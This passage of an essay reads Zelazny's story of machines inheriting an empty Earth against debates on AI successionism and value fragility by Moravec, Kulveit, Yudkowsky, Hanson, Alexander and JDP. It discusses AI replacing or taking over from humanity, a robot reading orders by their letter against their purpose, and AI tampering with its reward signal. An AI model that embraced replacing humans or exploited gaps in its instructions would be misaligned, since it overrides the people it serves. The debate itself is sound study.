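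Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked Moravec far more fiercely. Platt reports that he called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but does not give Weizenbaum's reasons. The comparison makes most sense as a warning about what happens once people accept that some beings are obsolete and that superior ones should replace them.

Moravec does not call for anyone's death. He told Platt that people would choose robots freely in the market, and his 1994 paper reserves the Earth for ordinary humans, with votes, pensions and police protection. This answers the charge if the charge is that he preached violence, but his attitude to the people concerned is less reassuring. He told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the Earth, that humanity would probably not last long after that, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". When Platt asked about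 people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionist views are false and dangerous, but most of the essay is about why they might spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Kulveit argues that any set of ideas that relieves this discomfort tends to spread, and that people can assemble one from ideas already in circulation, such as that humans are cruel and foolish, that AI is our child, and that history is going this way regardless. The essay uses Moravec and Sutton as examples of the idea that AI is our child.

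The best reply, from a reader commenting on the essay, was that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit agreed that several different examples would have been better, and admitted having similar concerns about the ideas of those who expect doom. An appendix does answer the successionists directly, with arguments that don't depend on the psychology being right. One is that humans are still far from the limits of their own wisdom, and that a wiser humanity might one day decide on a handover that people now are in no position to make.

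Another commenter doubted that successionists feel the discomfort at all, and thought most of them never consider the downsides. Moravec seems to be an example. He was building toy robots at ten, long before he had any dangerous research to justify. When Platt asked why the idea of transcending humanity made him so happy, he laughed and suggested that his endorphin levels might have been wrong since childhood.

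Kulveit's explanation would work just as well on Zelazny's readers. People who fear that machines will replace them may well find its flattery comforting.

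## Whether human values reach the machines

Arguments for welcoming machine heirs usually assume that the heirs will carry on something human. In Zelazny's story this could happen in three ways: the machines follow human orders, they read human books, and one of them eventually gets a human body.

### Following orders

The orders humans gave the machines last longest without changing. Solcom is still rebuilding ten thousand years after it created Frost. When Frost carries Mordel across North America, they pass over rebuilt cities where nothing moves except Frost's builders and maintainers.

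Some of what people cared about survives in the machines' orders. Solcom applies the burial directive to the last man's bones as soon as the Ore-Crusher sets them down. Somebody once thought the dead deserved burial, and the machines still act on that belief, however they understand death.

But an order conveys only as much of its purpose as its wording expresses. When Solcom rebukes Frost for entering Bright Defile, it says that "the forbidden is implied in the imperative". Frost answers, "It is not stated." He reads the burial directive just as narrowly. It says "immediately", but he buries the people from under the ice only after taking their cells, and Solcom does not object.

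In their feud, Solcom and Divcom lose sight of their purpose. During one visit, Frost tells Mordel that while they were talking he destroyed two cities Divcom had begun to build. Divcom has meanwhile blown up four of Solcom's bridges, and Mordel complains that one of them should have stood a quarter-mile further down the river, although nobody would have crossed it in either place.

In a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Conitzer imagines something similar with humans in the machines' place. His humans serve ant colonies and kill an anteater to protect them. When the ants begin dying in large numbers, the humans don't know whether they should respond, so they go on supporting the ants that remain. The colonies collapse, but the narrator is not especially troubled, because "we continued to do our tasks well".

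### Books and a body

Frost learns some human concepts completely from books. He does not know what a price is until Mordel shows him *Principles of Economics*. After one reading he can reject Mordel's terms and propose his own, and he later offers Beta the whole Library "for less than I paid for it". He learns words for feelings less fully. When he tells Beta that he is sorry, he explains the word as a figure of speech meaning that he is kindly disposed. He uses the word correctly, but nothing suggests that he feels regret.

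The Library also has gaps. Many of its books list others that no longer exist, and Mordel says Divcom saved the rest only by accident. But more books might not have helped. Beta reads the same collection and learns to recognise human states from the outside, well enough to decide that Frost has suffered birth-trauma and withdrawn. Beta's remedy is to force him back into the body, so Beta seems to have learned from reading to identify suffering but not to mind it. However, a doctor who trusted the treatment might order it too.

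Things start to matter to Frost once he has a human body. Shortly before the transfer, he wonders what Solcom and Divcom will do, asks himself "What do I care?" and gives no answer. After five minutes as a man, he despairs that nothing matters. His despair suggests that he has begun to care, since a machine to which nothing had ever mattered would be unlikely to feel it.

A human body has other weaknesses as a way to pass human values to a machine. Frost loses most of his ability to measure when he takes one, and it gives him no moral ideas. Fear and loneliness are human feelings, but a person can feel both and still treat others badly. The method also depends on luck, since Frost needed frozen corpses with a few cells that could still be revived.

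### Wanting before understanding

Frost wants to be human long before he understands humans. He first surveyed the Arctic simply because "he had wished to", and the carved tusks interested him because they seemed to go beyond pure function. At that stage he only wanted to know about Man. He comes to want to be one during the argument about the ice. Mordel first says that Frost cannot know what a man feels, then that he cannot be a man, and Frost stakes his freedom on proving the second claim wrong.

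The reader on the Time Team site describes Frost as an AI who realises that he must become human to understand man. That fits his later experiments, but Frost commits himself to becoming a man when he has read only four of Mordel's books. By the time Beta asks what he will do as a man, becoming one has long been "a goal in itself".

Zelazny connects Frost's strangeness with the solar flare, and adds that Solcom was not certain Frost was the product it had originally wanted. He never says outright that the flare caused Frost's interest in humanity, but he offers no other explanation. So the one machine that brings humanity back does so because of a fault in its making, not because anybody designed it to care about people. Beta's case suggests that such an interest can spread without an accident, even if it takes one to start it. Zelazny mentions no accident in Beta's making, yet Beta picks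 up the interest by asking Frost one question after another, because leaving a problem unfinished "disturbs my circuits".

Mordel, by contrast, explains art and feeling better than Frost can, but never shows any desire to be a man. Understanding people doesn't guarantee goodwill towards them either. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that psychopaths also grow up in human society and learn how to deal with people, but use the knowledge to exploit them.

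### The fragility of value

The following arguments come from the debate on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. Zelazny does not appear in any of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a good future will not come about unless human values shape it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

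- Human value has many parts, including some that people rarely notice.
- For certain parts, losing just one would ruin the future even if a mind kept all the others.
- Intelligence does not replace a missing part, because these values come from human evolution and most possible minds would not share them.
- Valuable things appear only when something that values them acts to create them.

He concludes that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth.

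Yudkowsky supports the second premise with imaginary minds that each lack one thing. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring what the feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made discoveries or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

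Yudkowsky argues that boredom is useful to an intelligent mind only up to a point. In his view, most minds pursuing a goal would explore for as long as exploring helped them reach it, then repeat the best option they had found. He thinks wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

"Metamorals" seems to mean the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. Because the inheritance includes these standards, Yudkowsky can accept a future unlike the present. He says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he requires that some inherited standard guide the changes, so that they are improvements and not just noise. He would hope to find sentient beings, enjoyment, variety, discovery and free choice, among other things. He warns that these few words hide a lot of detail, so a mind that had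 learned only the words, as Frost learned "sorry", would not have inherited enough.

The imaginary minds show that some omissions would be disastrous, but not how likely people are to build a mind with one of them. Yudkowsky leaves most of the defence of his third premise to other essays, so that premise is probably the best place to start questioning the argument.

By Yudkowsky's standard, the Earth before Frost's change is worth very little. Solcom and Divcom have been building and demolishing for ages without tiring of it, and if none of the machines can feel, nobody enjoys the results. Yudkowsky also says that human values will not return once their physical basis is gone, because "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". Frost is an exception, since he wants to bring something human back. But his wish depends on a solar flare, and carrying it out depends on frozen cells,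 and nobody could rely on having either.

How Frost succeeds also fits Yudkowsky's reasoning. Yudkowsky holds that the standard for improvement is in "our brains alone", and Frost fails until he grows a human brain. The Earth then has such a brain again, along with the Library to educate it. Yudkowsky would still ask how much of human morality one lonely man with a machine's memories has inherited.

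### Have values always drifted?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this kind of argument proves far too much. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) replies to a newer version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson reads it, the book argues that nobody can predict a mind's wants from how it was made, just as nobody could have predicted from evolution that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. The book also says that joy is rare among possible minds, so AI will probably want something other than a happy world.

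Hanson objects that both claims would apply equally to our own descendants, who will change in ways we cannot predict and become more powerful than we are. If that is enough to make AI deadly and worthless, it should be enough to make our descendants deadly and worthless. He doubts that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about what an AI will later want, and that people can influence AI only at the start. Some people answer that AI would change faster. Hanson replies that human culture also changes quickly, and that he isn't sure why speed in clock time should matter.

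In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases earlier conversations in which Hanson told the AI researcher Katja Grace that attitudes to family, work and religion have all changed greatly through history. Hanson also asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. Someone might accept losing a favourite song if hip hop survived, losing hip hop if music did, or even losing music if people still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. Hanson could find no principle for where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value.

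A commenter whom Hanson addressed as an author of the book replied to him with a comparison to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to a car's design will ruin it, but knowledgeable changes may work. In the same way, the commenter argued, beings who love fun can preserve it by choosing to make others who love it. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias by asking whether such knowledgeable changes were any easier to make in human descendants than in AI.

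That question does not answer the engine comparison, which is about whether anyone is steering, not who the descendants are. Hanson has a better answer in the conversations Lantz paraphrased, where he says that argument has seldom changed people's values. If he is right, history was mostly drift, and the engine still runs. In another of these conversations, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because of the physical and biological features of human beings. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether human biology has limited the drift, because machines would not have that protection.

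Zelazny's plot favours Mowshowitz, but only because Zelazny chose to have a human nervous system supply what Frost lacks. In one respect, though, the Earth before the change fits Hanson's worries better than Yudkowsky's. According to Lantz, Hanson fears a civilisation that controls its descendants so tightly that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. Solcom and Divcom drift too little, and Frost is the first machine to drift very far.

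Hanson also expects AIs to carry on human quarrels for ever, and to feel them vividly. Solcom and Divcom fit the first part of that prediction. Hanson might have mixed feelings about the ending, because he wants descendants to choose what they become. Frost does choose, before he changes his mind, but he chooses an ancestral form and then orders the other machines to go on maintaining the Earth.

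### What successors might keep

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a position between these two in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He can imagine AIs with their own art, philosophy and political squabbles, who colonise the galaxy and remember humans fondly. He can also imagine a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips and is not even conscious. His view of being succeeded depends on which of these the future resembles, and he picks out several things to look for:

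- consciousness, whose disappearance might be a total loss
- separate individuals, and not one hive mind
- art, science, philosophy and curiosity.

Alexander argues that a machine pursuing any goal will do some science, since even making paperclips requires physics. He is less sure about art. Music in particular may be a by-product of how human brains are built, and ruthless optimisation for another goal could remove it.

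Earth before Frost's change has more of the items on this list than one might expect. Frost, Beta and Mordel are clearly separate individuals, Solcom and Divcom are in political conflict, and Frost's hobby shows curiosity well beyond the needs of his job. But the machines have no art, and it is doubtful whether they are conscious. After the change, at least one being is conscious. Frost also has a use for poetry for the first time, when he recites Housman to Beta because he is lonely.

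Alexander adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. He bases this on rights to life, liberty and property. The machines in Zelazny's story meet this condition because they took the Earth from nobody, but they show little respect for liberty when they push Frost back into the body. Alexander does not expect AIs he would trust with the future to appear by default. He thinks people have to work to make them, which nobody in the story did.

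In *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, JDP takes a more favourable view of imperfect successors. JDP guesses that a murderous successor species would still achieve about 70% of the value humans could have achieved, provided it learned from human culture and had broadly human motives. JDP therefore prefers a 10% risk of such successors killing everyone to a 15% risk of a nuclear war that kills most people and ends industrial civilisation for good. JDP would prefer the nuclear risk if the successor were a machine that only made paperclips.

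JDP then takes tests from Yudkowsky's list and estimates how likely AI successors are to pass them. The estimates are 80% for being conscious, 90% for there being more than one of them, 99% for caring about each other, 90% for getting bored, 80% for not simply tampering with their own reward signal, and 90% for continuing to learn. Their product is 46%, which JDP lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent, which is unlikely. JDP advises taking the numbers "seriously but not literally".

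JDP also multiplies the chances of failing each test, and gets about four in ten million for a future that keeps nothing of value. The essay departs from Yudkowsky here. If losing one essential part is enough to ruin everything, the relevant figure is the chance of failing at least one test, which is 54% on the same estimates.

JDP expects boredom for a practical reason. Systems that predict what comes next tend to get stuck repeating themselves, so working AI agents will need something that breaks the loop, and human boredom may be a version of this. Solcom and Divcom evidently have no such mechanism. They easily meet another of JDP's conditions, that anything wanting to count as a descendant "had best consider me its ancestor", because they revere Man and never question his orders, but they still keep blowing up each other's bridges.

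After the change, Frost and Beta could meet most of JDP's tests, since there would be two of them and they want each other's company. But JDP does not require successors to have human bodies, so if Frost could already feel as a metal cube, he might have met the same tests without the change.
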